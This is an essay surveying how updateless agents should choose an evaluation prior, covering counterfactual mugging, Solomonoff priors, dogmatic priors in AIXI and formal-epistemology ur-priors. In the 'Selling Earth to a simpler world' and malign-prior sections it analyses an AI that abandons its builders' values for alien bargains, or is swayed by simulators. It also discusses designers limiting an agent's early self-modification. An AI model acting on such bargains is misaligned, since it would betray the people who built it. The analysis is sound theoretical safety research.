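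But before its creation, the agent has observed nothing, so in Wyeth's view it would have to choose its policy knowing only what pure reason can tell it about the universe. Any faults in its prior would probably have much larger effects, and Wyeth doubts that any class of priors would be safe without near-perfect knowledge of our universe.

In Planting Flowers, for example, suppose the creator might be careless and run the code without checking it, and let x be the prior probability of this. If the agent plants, it exists either way, and planting is worth 7. If it doesn't plant, it exists only if the creator is careless, so not planting is worth 10x. Planting is better if x is below 0.7. An agent that knows nothing about how people write software might set x at 0.5 and plant. If a better-informed estimate of x would have been 0.9, not planting was worth 9, and the agent has adopted the worse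 policy.

The agent might limit the damage with a policy of planting unless it learns that nobody checked the code. This policy is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.5 by the agent's own prior, as long as a careful creator asks only what the agent would do after a check. If the creator insists on an agent that would plant no matter what it learned, the conditional policy fails the test, and the agent has to plant even when it knows that nobody checked.

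Some people might defend the earliest standpoint by arguing that every mathematically possible universe exists and that agents who adopt this standpoint might outperform others across that multiverse. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe in such a multiverse and expects agents that care only about our universe to outcompete those that care about all of them. A commenter on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* warned that an agent that disregards too much of what it knows may hand control to beings that we do not think exist, while one that disregards too little may miss chances to cooperate with distant agents.

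However, a prior can leave open whether the agent will exist and still include detailed knowledge of the world. Just before running the code, the creator doesn't know whether the agent will exist but knows a great deal about Earth. An agent could use the creator's beliefs at that moment as its evaluation prior. The table below compares this option with the three dates. It assumes that the agent's own first beliefs give Lizard World a weight of 0.001, and that the agent sees one of Omega's coins land tails within its first 30 observations.

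| Evaluation prior | Plants the flowers? | Sacrifices $100 for the lizards? | Pays Omega for that coin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before creation, with no knowledge of the world | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At creation | No | Yes | Yes |
| After 30 observations | No | No | No |
| The creator's beliefs just before running the code | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row looks best, but someone has to decide which facts the prior should include. The creator's beliefs are late enough to rule out the lizards and early enough to leave the creator's own decision open. They would be too late if the creator's employer had also predicted what the agent would do and funded the project on that basis, because the prior would then have to leave the funding decision open as well.

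### Why not just commit at the later date?

An agent could instead use the beliefs it had at or shortly after its creation as its prior. Wyeth finds this more sensible, but asks why the agent should not make its commitments then. If it did, it would not need to return to those beliefs later.

He answers that no agent can think through every possible commitment at once. Suppose an agent knows the basic facts of its world on day 1, sees a coin land tails on day 500, and first thinks about games like Omega's on day 1,000. It made no commitment on day 1 because the idea had not occurred to it. An updating agent that then learns Omega was using that coin will refuse to pay. An updateless agent with a day-1 prior will pay, because it asks what it would have committed to on day 1 if it had thought of it.

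Instead of making a long list of commitments, an agent could resolve on day 1 to act from then on as its day-1 self would have wished. But it would first have to think of this resolution and see why it was worth making. The updateless rule helps agents that realise only later that a commitment would have been valuable.

Wyeth observes that Dai's theory uses the earlier self's mathematical beliefs as well as its beliefs about the world, so an agent might follow a bad policy forever because it once made a mistake in mathematics.

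### Choosing a policy from what one knows now

Wyeth's alternative is an agent that applies evidential decision theory (EDT), which judges a choice by what it is evidence for, to whole policies. At whatever moment the agent considers the matter, it uses everything it knows, rather than an earlier prior, to find the best policy for the future and binds itself to that policy. Forum writers call the resulting agent "son of EDT".

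Such an agent does well in any problem of this type that it anticipated. Wyeth thinks this is arguably all we can reasonably ask. If the agent considers Omega's game before the toss, it commits to paying. In the ten-coin model, it loses only the deals whose coins landed before it chose its policy.

The agent also won't plant in Planting Flowers. By the time it can choose a policy, it knows that it exists, and by its current beliefs planting loses 3 and gains nothing. A careful creator who foresees this will never run it. The agent also refuses to pay in Nesov's original game, which it first hears of after the toss, unless it has already adopted a policy general enough to cover that game. Wyeth expects the agent to act much less reasonably than an updateless one only in cases that involve its creation.

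Wyeth's follow-up, *Pitfalls of building UDT agents*, argues that an agent has a reason to stop updating only for its future decisions. He sees no strong reason for it to undo updates it has already made. He advises people who want to become updateless to use a fairly recent set of beliefs, perhaps everything they know at that moment. He also thinks that people have lost almost nothing so far by not being updateless, since the real world contains essentially no problems like Omega's. But people's experience is weak evidence about agents whose creators can read their code before running them, because those agents are more likely to face a test like the one in Planting Flowers.

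### An agent that can rewrite itself at birth

The alternative works well only if the agent has learned enough before it chooses its policy. Wyeth acknowledges that an agent free to modify itself without restriction might start doing so as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing. If it gave Lizard World a probability of 0.001 at that point, it would bind itself to the same $100 sacrifice as an updateless agent whose prior dates from then.

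The agent might be somewhat safer in practice. It can use whatever mathematics it already knows each time it modifies itself, and it may need to do a lot of mathematics before it concludes that it should modify itself. Wyeth suspects this delay would be useful, but that depends on how the agent works, since an agent that reached the conclusion quickly would gain little.

*Pitfalls of building UDT agents* describes two ways to prevent premature commitments. Designers could stop the agent from changing its own code until it has roughly human intelligence. Or they could build an agent that doesn't initially want to change itself, either by giving it a prior that makes it cautious about self-modification or by making it trust only its designers to alter its code. The first method doesn't change the agent's initial beliefs, but it works only if the restriction holds. With a cautious prior, the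 designers again have to choose the right initial beliefs.

### What would the agent turn into?

Wyeth assumes that a powerful agent that can modify itself would eventually act somewhat like an updateless one. Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that an agent following evidential decision theory would not turn itself into a standard updateless agent.

In his example, Alice and Bob each choose a program to play a game for them. Each program can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can deploy a program that never pays, or an updateless program that starts from her prior and treats its own decision as evidence about what Bob's updateless program will do. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Bob will deploy his updateless program. Neither side can observe or predict the other.

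If Alice deploys the updateless program, it will calculate that paying is worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 and that not paying is worth about nothing, so it will pay. But Alice believes her choice of program is no evidence about what Bob or his program will do. If she expects Bob's updateless program to pay, she expects to receive $5 on average whichever program she deploys, and the updateless one would cost her $1. So she deploys the program that never pays.

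The result depends on Alice's choice being less closely linked to Bob's than the two updateless programs' choices are to each other. If the link were as close, she would expect either both sides to pay, which is worth $9 to her, or neither to pay, so she would deploy the updateless program. Finnveden notes that deploying it would also be much better if each side could see what the other had deployed. Without such a link between choices, an agent may have no incentive to become updateless in the standard sense, even if it is free to rewrite itself.

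Finnveden suspects that the successor would instead benefit those whose decisions were correlated with its parent's when the parent chose it. The date of the choice would still be special, but the successor could keep learning about the situation at that date. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. Alice thinks it equally likely that her paying raises the chance that Bob pays by 50 percentage points or by only 10. In the first case paying is worth $0.50, and in the second it is worth −$0.70, so always paying is worth −$0.10 on average. Finding out which case she is in, and paying only in the first, is worth $0.25 on average, minus the cost of finding out.

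When working out who could have influenced Alice, however, the successor would have to disregard the fact that her decision is already settled. Otherwise it would conclude that nobody could have, and would have no reason to benefit any of them.

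## Can a universal or simplicity prior serve as the standpoint?

A rule that assigns probabilities without any evidence could supply an evaluation prior that predates the agent. Ray Solomonoff published the best-known rule of this kind in 1964. It treats each possible world as the output of a computer program and gives more weight to shorter programs. The resulting Solomonoff prior is the standard example of a universal prior.

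As *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains, this prior gives a probability to every finite string of symbols. The probability of a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

where |p| is the length of p in bits. The programs run on a universal machine, meaning a computer that can carry out any computation if it has the right program. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give an equivalent description: M(x) is the chance that the machine prints x when its program consists of random coin tosses. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n).

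Suppose that on some machine a 15-bit program prints zeros forever. M then assigns a string of 100 zeros a probability of at least 2^(−15), or about 1 in 33,000. A typical string of 100 coin tosses has no pattern, so a program that prints it has to contain the whole string, and M assigns that string a probability of about 2^(−100). A predictor that uses M and has seen 100 zeros will therefore expect another zero. There is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever print anything more, so nobody can compute M exactly, and any real agent would have to approximate it.

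### A score over every computable world

The prior's main attraction is its breadth, since it gives every computable world some weight. It also contains no opinions about physics, history or human affairs, only a preference for short descriptions. (It does not cover uncertainty about what a known program will output, such as a digit of pi.)

The approach in *Towards a New Decision Theory* needs something like Solomonoff's prior, though the paper does not mention it. Dai suggested that an agent should by default consider every mathematical structure, because all of them might exist physically or we might care about them directly, but this leaves their relative weights open. According to *Pitfalls of building UDT agents*, an updateless agent in the standard picture uses something like the Solomonoff prior or believes in a mathematical multiverse.

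Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, used the prior more explicitly, to score the programs that someone might load into a piece of hardware. A program's score is the average utility of the physical universe, supposing that the process that builds the agent chooses that program. The average is taken over all computable universes, using their Solomonoff weights without updating on any observations. Kosoy's score therefore uses a standpoint that predates the agent, as in Planting Flowers.

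### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose a translator of c bits lets a second machine run any program written for the first. Moving to the second machine then makes the shortest program for a world at most c bits longer, so the world's weight falls by a factor of at most 2^c. If c is 20, which is less than three characters of ordinary text, that factor is about a million.

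For a predictor that updates, a factor of a million does little harm. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that, up to a fixed constant,

Σ over t of E[(M_t − μ_t)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

where μ_t is the true probability that the next bit is 1, M_t is the probability the predictor gives it, E is the average over the sequences that might occur, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. The sum runs over an endless series of predictions, yet it is finite. Adding 20 bits to K(μ) raises the limit by about 6.9. Giving even odds to something certain costs 0.25, so this is the cost of about 28 uninformed guesses. If the sequence follows a fixed pattern, then a predictor that always bets on the likelier bit makes at most K errors, where K is the length of the shortest program for the sequence, and the 20 bits add at most 20 errors.

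An updateless agent with cross-branch stakes has no such protection. Suppose it can give up $100 on Earth to bring about a gain in another world. It compares the loss and the gain after multiplying each by the weight of the world where it occurs. Those weights depend on the machine, so the terms the agent will accept do too.

| Shortest program for Earth | Shortest program for the other world | Gain there that justifies losing $100 here |
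|---|---|---|
| 500 bits | 500 bits | $100 |
| 500 bits | 480 bits | about a hundredth of a cent |
| 480 bits | 500 bits | about $105 million |

As in Lizard World, learning that it is on Earth does not change the agent's rate of exchange between the two worlds.

Kosoy noticed a similar weakness in the scoring proposal and illustrated it with creatures called Snarks. They produce a lot of utility when they see a robot whose program consists entirely of zeros, and they eat any other robot. If the chosen machine gives the Snarks' world a very short program, the string of zeros gets the highest score, although a robot that ran it would do nothing intelligent. Kosoy proposed starting with a "child" program that can observe but not act. The child writes the program for the adult agent, and its score depends only on what it writes. Kosoy hoped this would make the choice of machine matter less,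 but had not proved it.

It would be better to find a machine that is natural in some sense. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who weighted machines by how easily they can simulate one another and looked for weights that stay the same when the process is repeated, but no such weights exist. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some reference machine, but then someone has to choose the reference machine.

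### Selling Earth to a simpler world

In *Policy Alignment*, Demski considers an AI that knows exactly what humans value but scores its policies with a broad prior like Solomonoff's. Suppose some world has a shorter program than ours, and beings with Omega's powers of prediction live there. They offer to promote human values in their world if the AI promotes alien values in most other worlds, including Earth.

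Suppose Earth's future is worth 1 to humans if the AI serves them and 0 if it serves the aliens. If the aliens' world has a program 20 bits shorter than ours, it gets about a million times the weight. The AI should therefore agree to serve the aliens here, leaving the people who built it with nothing, if the aliens will produce more than about a millionth of the value it could have produced on Earth.

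Demski calls this case "too updateless". He does not think this particular bargain is very probable, but finds it quite plausible that some strange worlds outweigh ours in the Solomonoff prior and might offer something similar. *Pitfalls of building UDT agents* describes a tax through which an updateless agent may benefit other universes at the expense of ours, but says there may be no opportunity for such trades in practice.

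In Lizard World, the excessive weight came from a mistaken early belief, which more careful judgement at the start might have avoided. Here it comes from a general rule rather than a careless estimate. The designers adopted the rule because it seemed neutral, and it gives the aliens' world more weight only because that world's program is shorter.

### The malign-prior argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior is "malign" even for an agent that only wants to make good predictions. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) restates the argument with two universes. In one, Predictoria, a predictor relies on the universal prior for important decisions. The other, Adversaria, has simple laws and evolves life, and its inhabitants want to influence other universes. They run many simulations of universes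 like Predictoria, choose moments when someone there faces an important decision, and change what happens in the simulation afterwards.

Until such a moment, the real Predictoria and the simulations produce the same observations, so the predictor has to consider both. It may expect punishment for a decision the simulators would dislike and therefore avoid it, even though no one will interfere in the real Predictoria.

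The argument works only if the prior gives the simulations enough weight. A hypothesis about the real Predictoria must specify the laws of physics and where in the universe the observations come from. The universal prior does not assume that they come from a thinking being, so it also allows for observations from the inside of a star. A hypothesis that the observations are simulated must specify the simulation's place within Adversaria, but that part of the description is shorter because the inhabitants simulate only decision makers. Wyeth had previously thought that if the prior gave simulators significant weight, we should take them seriously too. He changed his mind partly because the prior does not account for its user being part of the universe it describes, so the extra weight for simulators may be a mistake.

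Wyeth still doubts that the prior is malign in practice. Adversaria must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants must care very much about other universes. If there are several such civilisations, they may also need to coordinate. Predictoria should be fairly simple too, and the predictor must be able to reason about what the simulators want. Adversaria also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without interference. Dai replied that the inhabitants could stop each simulation after intervening and start another from a more recent state of Predictoria, so new simulations would replace those the evidence had ruled out.

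The bargain in *Policy Alignment* needs fewer of these steps.

| Requirement | To mislead a predictor | To bargain with an updateless agent |
|---|---|---|
| A simple world whose inhabitants want to influence others | Yes | Yes |
| An agent that can work out what they want | Yes | Yes |
| Simulations that match the agent's observations | Yes | No |
| A short description of where the observations come from | Yes | No |
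| Enough weight left after later evidence | Yes | No |

The aliens have to predict the agent's policy, but they don't need to make the agent doubt where it is. They also don't need to describe its place in the universe, because an updateless agent can score whole worlds instead of streams of observations. Once the agent has computed its policy, no amount of ordinary experience on Earth counts against the deal.

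The forum post *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that Christiano's argument works only if understanding the prior well enough to control it takes less computing power than using it. A commenter replied that such differences are common, since algorithms for the same problem can vary enormously in efficiency. The bargain also requires a difference, but perhaps a smaller one, because the aliens only have to predict whether the agent will keep to the deal.

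In the discussion of Wyeth's essay, one reader suggested that a better decision theory would solve the problem, because simulators would have no reason to simulate an agent whose policy was to ignore them. Another replied that the agent still needs beliefs to choose that policy, and those beliefs might already be malign. Even if the first reader is right about threats, an updateless agent has no similar reason to refuse the aliens' offer, because the deal makes it better off by its own prior.

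### When an agent must act in order to learn

Solomonoff's bound applies to a predictor that sees the next bit regardless of what it predicts. An agent's evidence depends on its actions, and Leike and Hutter show that updating may then fail to correct a bad universal prior. Their results concern AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI starts with a universal prior over all computable environments, updates on what it observes, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less.

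One can construct a bad prior from any universal prior ξ and any computable policy, such as doing nothing. The construction uses an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives the agent zero reward forever once it does anything else. Leike and Hutter call this punishment "hell". The bad prior is a mixture that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. The mixture is still a universal prior, because every computable environment has some weight.

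Suppose ε is 0.01 and doing nothing earns an average reward of 0.05. While the agent does nothing, both hypotheses predict its observations equally well, so the odds between them stay at 100 to 1 however long it watches. Any other action leads to hell with probability 100/101. Even if the action would earn the maximum reward of 1 under ξ, its expected reward is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. This is less than 0.05, so the agent keeps doing nothing. The theorem generalizes this to any computable policy and any ε. After any history in which the agent has followed the policy and the policy's value under ξ is still above ε, the agent's only optimal action is to keep following it.

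Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, though it is not dogmatic in Gaifman and Snir's sense, since it gives every computable environment a probability above zero. The machine that produces it need not differ much from an ordinary one. With ε at 0.01, a seven-bit translator is enough to run the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic one. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, but that description is short for a policy such as doing nothing.

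In one example, AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits, and the dogmatic prior makes it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, whereas random guessing would get half right. If the agent cares only about its next reward, it predicts well, because the threat of later punishment has no effect. Updating also works in some environments where no action does permanent damage, provided that the agent looks further and further ahead.

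The theorem also applies to an updateless agent, because rewards in these environments depend only on what the agent actually does and observes, not on what it would have done in other branches. An updateless agent with the same prior would therefore act as AIXI does. Leike and Hutter also consider a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. An updateless agent with that prior would score its policies by the same average. For any computable policy, even doing nothing, some choice of universal machine puts its score close to the maximum. An AIXI built with one machine can also score close to the minimum when measured with another.

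Asking for a policy that is good under every prior does not help much. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal over the computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in one. This is because for any two policies, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's 2016 thesis, extends the dogmatic prior result beyond the set of environments in the original proof to sets that do not contain the mixture ξ. It pairs each environment with a copy that punishes any departure from the policy, and gives the copy much more weight.

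Designers can reduce the problem by making the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes the dogmatic prior as a notable failure of AIXI, and suggests Thompson sampling as one way to reduce it. An agent using this method picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. In the example, it would sometimes act on ξ, try something other than doing nothing, and discover that no punishment follows. But exploration is risky if some mistakes are permanent. Leike and Hutter discuss one exploring agent that eventually does well by their weakest useful standard, but only by taking actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

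Exploration could help an updateless agent that is afraid of hell, because its policy can specify what to do if no punishment comes. It doesn't help with the aliens' bargain, which the agent may accept even if it is certain that it lives on Earth.

### Is the bargain right if the prior is?

As with Lizard World, someone who accepts the prior can say that the agent in *Policy Alignment* makes no mistake. The question here is whether program length can justify giving the aliens' world a million times the weight of ours.

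Solomonoff's bound does not justify using a universal prior as the standpoint. The bound shows that M predicts well after enough evidence, but it holds for every universal machine, including machines whose relative weights for the two worlds differ by a factor of a million. It therefore gives no reason to trust any one machine's weights before the evidence is in. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* says that people sometimes move from using Solomonoff's method for prediction to believing that all computations exist, and calls this a hidden extra assumption.

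Some people defend that belief on grounds of simplicity. A short program can run all other programs by taking turns among them, so a universe that contains every computable world may have a shorter description than ours alone. But explaining what we observe also requires specifying where we are in this collection, which takes about as many bits as the shorter description saves. The argument also requires choosing a machine on which to measure the lengths.

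The weights might instead express how much the agent cares about each world. But designers who chose the Solomonoff prior would then have to care about one world a million times less than another because its program was 20 bits longer on their machine, and to reverse that preference if they switched to a machine on which its program was the shorter one. Few people seem likely to have such values.

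A reader of Demski's essay argued that a good prior would give such strange worlds little weight, and that working out what a good prior contains is a task for philosophy. That seems right, but a prior chosen this way gets its weights from a judgement about which worlds are plausible, not from program length alone. Even the essay's imaginary critic, who defends updateless agents throughout, would give an agent exactly our own prior rather than Solomonoff's, because an agent with a broader prior gives up utility for the sake of worlds we don't believe in.

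### Would another measure of simplicity help?

A prior might also penalize programs for the time they take to run. In a simple version, a program p has weight 2^(−|p|) divided by its running time. A world whose program is 20 bits shorter than Earth's but takes a million times as long to run then has about the same weight as Earth. The penalty would limit bargains with worlds that need a very long computation before anyone evolves who could propose one.

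However, our own universe also seems to need an enormous amount of computation, so a penalty on running time lowers its weight too and gives an advantage to any simple world that runs faster. One reader of Wyeth's essay proposed a strict cut-off instead, with equal weights for all programs up to a certain length that finish within a certain time. This predictor's total error is still bounded relative to that of any program inside the cut-off. Another reader pointed out that such cut-offs usually exclude our universe. The predictor would then work only because some efficient program can forecast our observations without simulating the whole universe, and that program might have goals of its own.

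The reader who proposed the cut-off was content with that, since he only wanted good predictions. An updateless agent needs more from its prior because it has to score what happens to people in each possible world, and an efficient forecasting program might contain no people.

### Limiting what distant worlds can offer

Designers might keep the universal prior's breadth but limit how much an agent's actions in one world can matter in another. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* considers this option. The critic in the essay objects that designers would need to explain why reality has the same limit, or else they would be asking the agent to believe something false. Demski concedes, for now, that reality does not rule out large stakes across worlds. He compares the limit to learning theory's assumption that there are no traps, which people make so they can study learning, not because they think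 the world is safe.

Bounded utility is easier to defend, because it limits how much the agent can care about any world without making a claim about what exists. Suppose that no world can be worth more than 1, and that the aliens' world has a million times Earth's weight. The aliens want the agent's services in ten million worlds of Earth's weight and offer a separate reward for each. The reward for serving them on Earth is then at most a ten-millionth, which counts a million times over, so the agent will give up at most about a tenth of Earth's value.

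In a comment on the essay, Demski pointed out that the aliens in such a world might reward an agent only if it complied everywhere. The total reward would still have to exceed the total loss, so if all ten million worlds had the same amount to lose, the agent would again give up at most a tenth of the value of each. But if the agent had nothing to lose in the other worlds, it would be willing to give up everything on Earth. The limit therefore protects Earth only if the aliens also want large sacrifices in many other worlds.

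Demski also describes an idea he credits to Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor. The agent would treat its hypotheses as parties to a negotiation and weight them according to the deal they reached, rather than giving each a fixed weight. It might then discount some worlds as "too greedy". But in counterfactual mugging, the tails branch pays and gets nothing back, so it has no reason to agree unless the payment is part of a larger deal. Demski's open problems include finding a workable version of this idea and determining whether it would justify mostly ignoring Lizard World.

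## Can the ur-priors of formal epistemology supply the standpoint?

Program length is only one way to weigh possibilities before any evidence comes in. Formal epistemologists, who use probability theory to study rational belief, often work with an ur-prior, a function that assigns credences (degrees of belief between 0 and 1) without reflecting any evidence. The Solomonoff prior could serve as an ur-prior, but an ur-prior could also reflect judgements of plausibility that have nothing to do with programs. An updateless agent might use an ur-prior as its evaluation prior.

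### Why epistemologists use ur-priors

Conditionalization, the standard rule for updating credences, conditions a person's earlier credences on new evidence. Suppose your credence that a fair coin will land heads is 0.5. You see it land heads, and your credence rises to 1. Later you forget the result. Your credence should presumably return to about 0.5, but conditionalization can't lower it, because a credence of 1 stays at 1 whatever evidence you condition on.

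Meacham (2016), in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, surveys a family of rules that avoid this result. Their common form is

cr(A) = up(A | E)

where cr(A) is the person's current credence in a claim A, up is the ur-prior, and E is all the evidence the person has now. Once you have forgotten how the coin landed, E contains only what you knew before the toss, so the rule gives 0.5 again. Yesterday's credences play no part in the calculation.

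For the same reason, most versions of the rule can correct mistakes. If you misjudged some evidence last week, conditioning last week's credences on today's news carries the mistake forward. The ur-prior rule instead gives you the credences you would have if you had judged the evidence correctly.

Conditioning the ur-prior afresh each morning corrects only mistakes in getting from the ur-prior to current beliefs. An updateless agent scores its policies with the ur-prior itself, so fresh conditioning does not cure lock-in if the ur-prior gives Lizard World too much weight.

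### Three readings

People often describe an ur-prior as the credences someone ought to have if they had no evidence. Meacham notes that every version of the rule implies this, since a person without evidence has nothing to condition on. He therefore distinguishes three more specific readings.

On the simplest interpretation, a person's ur-prior is the credence function they started life with. It is therefore much like the beliefs an agent has at its creation, and it has similar drawbacks. Someone might switch on a robot that already has the result of Omega's toss, tails, in its memory. The robot's initial credence in tails is then 1, so by that prior paying Omega is worth −$100. A being that had always existed would have no initial credences.

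This reading improves if the initial credences must be reasonable, as in David Lewis's 1980 account of chance. His Principal Principle is roughly that if a theory of chance and the history so far give an event a chance of one half, a reasonable initial credence in the event, given that theory and history, is also one half. Suppose an agent knows that Omega's coin is fair but has an initial credence of only 0.05 in heads. It would refuse to pay if it went by that credence. Lewis's principle corrects the 0.05 to 0.5, which makes paying the better policy. Requiring the ur-prior to be reasonable can therefore remove some early mistakes that an agent's actual first beliefs would lock in. The principle can't do the same for Lizard World unless there is a known chance that it exists.

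On the functional reading, a function is a person's ur-prior if conditioning it on their evidence at each moment yields their credences at that moment, even if no one ever held it. *Taking risks and picking posteriors* (Pettigrew 2020) draws a similar distinction between two accounts of what makes current credences rational. The doxastic account requires that you actually had rational priors and updated them rationally, while the propositional account requires only that some rational prior and some rational way of updating would produce your current credences.

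On the remaining reading, an ur-prior summarises a person's current standards for weighing evidence. It might represent what they are disposed to believe, intend to believe, or think they ought to believe given various bodies of evidence. Meacham favours this reading, with the requirement that the standards be rational, because it deals with all eight complaints about conditionalization that he considers.

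Brian Hedden's time-slice view fits best here. Hedden doubts that anyone can give a satisfactory account of personal identity over time, and concludes that past credences don't constrain present ones. A person's current evidence and standards then determine what they should believe. Timothy Williamson's evidential probability (2000), the probability of a claim on a person's total evidence, doesn't depend on past credences either. Hedden and Williamson both hold that any body of evidence makes exactly one state of belief rational, so on their views the standards a person ought to have are the same for everyone and never change.

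### The weight of what did not happen

Epistemologists need an ur-prior to determine what a person should believe given their evidence. An updateless agent also needs it to determine how probable its evidence was compared with evidence it never received.

Suppose a woman would give rain a credence of 0.8 if she saw a dark sky and 0.2 if she saw a clear one. A prior that gives the dark sky any probability λ between 0 and 1 can produce both credences. If she had a credence in rain before she looked, it must equal 0.2 + 0.6λ, so an earlier credence of 0.5 makes λ one half. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, shows that one can represent the change from a prior to several possible later credence functions as conditioning if and only if the prior and the later functions satisfy a general form of the reflection principle. That principle connects a person's present credences with their possible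 later ones, and the equation for rain is a simple instance of it.

The robot with tails in its memory has always been certain of tails, so it has no earlier credence that could settle x, the probability that the ur-prior gives to tails. Meacham points out that if someone has a piece of evidence at all times and any function fits their credences, then infinitely many do, and these functions can give the evidence any probability above zero. Paying Omega is the better policy only if x is below 10/11. The functional reading allows values above and below 10/11, so it doesn't determine whether the robot should pay. Lewis's principle would settle x if the robot knew the coin was fair, but it doesn't settle the weights of hypotheses that have no known chances.

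### Standards that change

A person's standards for weighing evidence can change. Meacham imagines two theories that fit all the available evidence, one simpler and the other better at unifying different phenomena. Someone who comes to care more about unification may reasonably shift credence towards the second theory without learning anything new about the world.

That is an advantage in an account of belief but causes trouble for an evaluation prior. Suppose Omega uses a machine instead of a coin. The machine has a 20 per cent chance of producing heads under the simpler theory and no chance under the unifying theory. If the agent's standards give the simpler theory a weight of 0.7, the chance of heads is 14 per cent, and a policy of paying is worth $140 − $86 = $54, so the agent would pay. If the agent later cuts that weight to 0.3, the chance falls to 6 per cent and the policy is worth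 $60 − $94 = −$34, so the agent would refuse.

Meacham's account has no rule for how standards should change, and he suggests there may not be one. An updateless agent could avoid the problem by using its standards from a particular date, but then it would have to choose the date.

### Choosing strategies by initial credences

Meacham has also connected ur-priors directly to choice, in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). The paper begins with cases in which people would do better if they could bind themselves to a plan. In one, from a 2004 paper by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Taking any given piece makes her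 slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she had stopped after 100 pieces, she would have had nearly the whole apple and avoided the loss.

In a case from Arntzenius that involves new information, the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games, and a gambler must bet on one team each time. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the gambler will win it.

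| | Bet on the Yankees | Bet on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| If the bet wins | $1 | $2 |
| If the bet loses | −$2 | −$1 |
| Average before the announcement | $0.70 | −$0.70 |

A gambler who follows evidential decision theory will bet on the Red Sox whether told that the bet will win or that it will lose, because a winning bet on the Red Sox pays more than one on the Yankees and a losing bet loses less. Over ten games, this gambler can expect to lose $7, while someone who committed to the Yankees before hearing any announcement could expect to win $7.

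Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argue that results like Eve's don't count against standard decision theory, because they arise only for people who can't bind themselves. Meacham replies that a person who can bind themselves has extra options and so faces a different decision. Pointing out that Eve would do well with those options doesn't make the theory's advice any better when she lacks them. Some rules also avoid the disasters without any binding. Meacham's own example, cohesive decision theory, gives each strategy S the value

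Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w), summed over all possible worlds w

where iu(w) is the utility the agent initially gave to w, and ic(w : S) is its initial credence in w on the supposition that it follows S. A strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. The agent performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to its present problem, whether or not it ever made a plan. (Where no strategy is the very best, as with Eve's apple, one that comes close enough will do.)

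This is nearly the updateless rule, with the initial credences as the evaluation prior. Meacham describes each decision problem partly by the agent's current credences, so an agent following one strategy can bet differently before and after the Red Sox have a good season.

### Objections to the rule

Several people asked Meacham why someone should do what seems reasonable by their initial credences rather than their current ones. He answers that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current credences, the question assumes what is in dispute. Otherwise, the case for the rule depends on whether it gives intuitively correct advice, and he thinks it often does better than the standard theory.

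Meacham admits that some of the rule's advice is counterintuitive. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, for example, you must decide whether to leave behind $1,000 that you can see. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, a strategy of taking one box whatever you see has an expected value of about $990,000, and a strategy of taking both has an expected value of about $11,000. The evidential version of the rule therefore recommends taking one box, even in the rare case where you can see that it is empty.

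His other example is an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Suppose an evening there without a drink is worth 2 to her, an evening at home 1, and an evening of drinking −10. Going and not drinking has the highest score, so under the rule she should go. But if she has an even chance of drinking once she is there, the expected value of going is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −4. The rule leaves out this chance because it scores each strategy on the supposition that she will follow it, and a more accurate ur-prior would not change that.

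What the rule requires also depends on what "initial" means. Meacham considers it arbitrary to use the first credences an agent happened to have, and finds it more attractive to use the ur-prior, the credences the agent ought to have with no evidence. He also reports a suggestion to use the initial credences of an ideal person in the agent's situation.

Meacham's motivating cases don't support going back as far as an ur-prior. Eve learns nothing that surprises her, so her case supports comparing whole strategies but not using old beliefs. The gambler does need older beliefs, but those from just before the first announcement are old enough. The best strategy under an ur-prior would take the teams' records into account, so it would lead to the same bets. The two standpoints differ when the stakes are high in a possibility the gambler ruled out long ago, such as Lizard World. In such cases,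 the intuitions Meacham relies on seem to favour the more recent beliefs.

### If there is only one rational ur-prior

Evidential Uniqueness is the thesis that any total body of evidence makes exactly one state of belief rational. If this holds even for someone with no evidence, there is a single ur-prior for everyone, and an updateless agent would not have to choose between priors.

On some accounts of evidence, however, everyone always has some. Meacham mentions a later proposal by Lewis that a person's evidence consists of the possibilities compatible with their present experience and memories. The thesis would then determine what to believe after seeing heads and after seeing tails, but it might not determine how probable each observation was beforehand, which an updateless agent needs to know.

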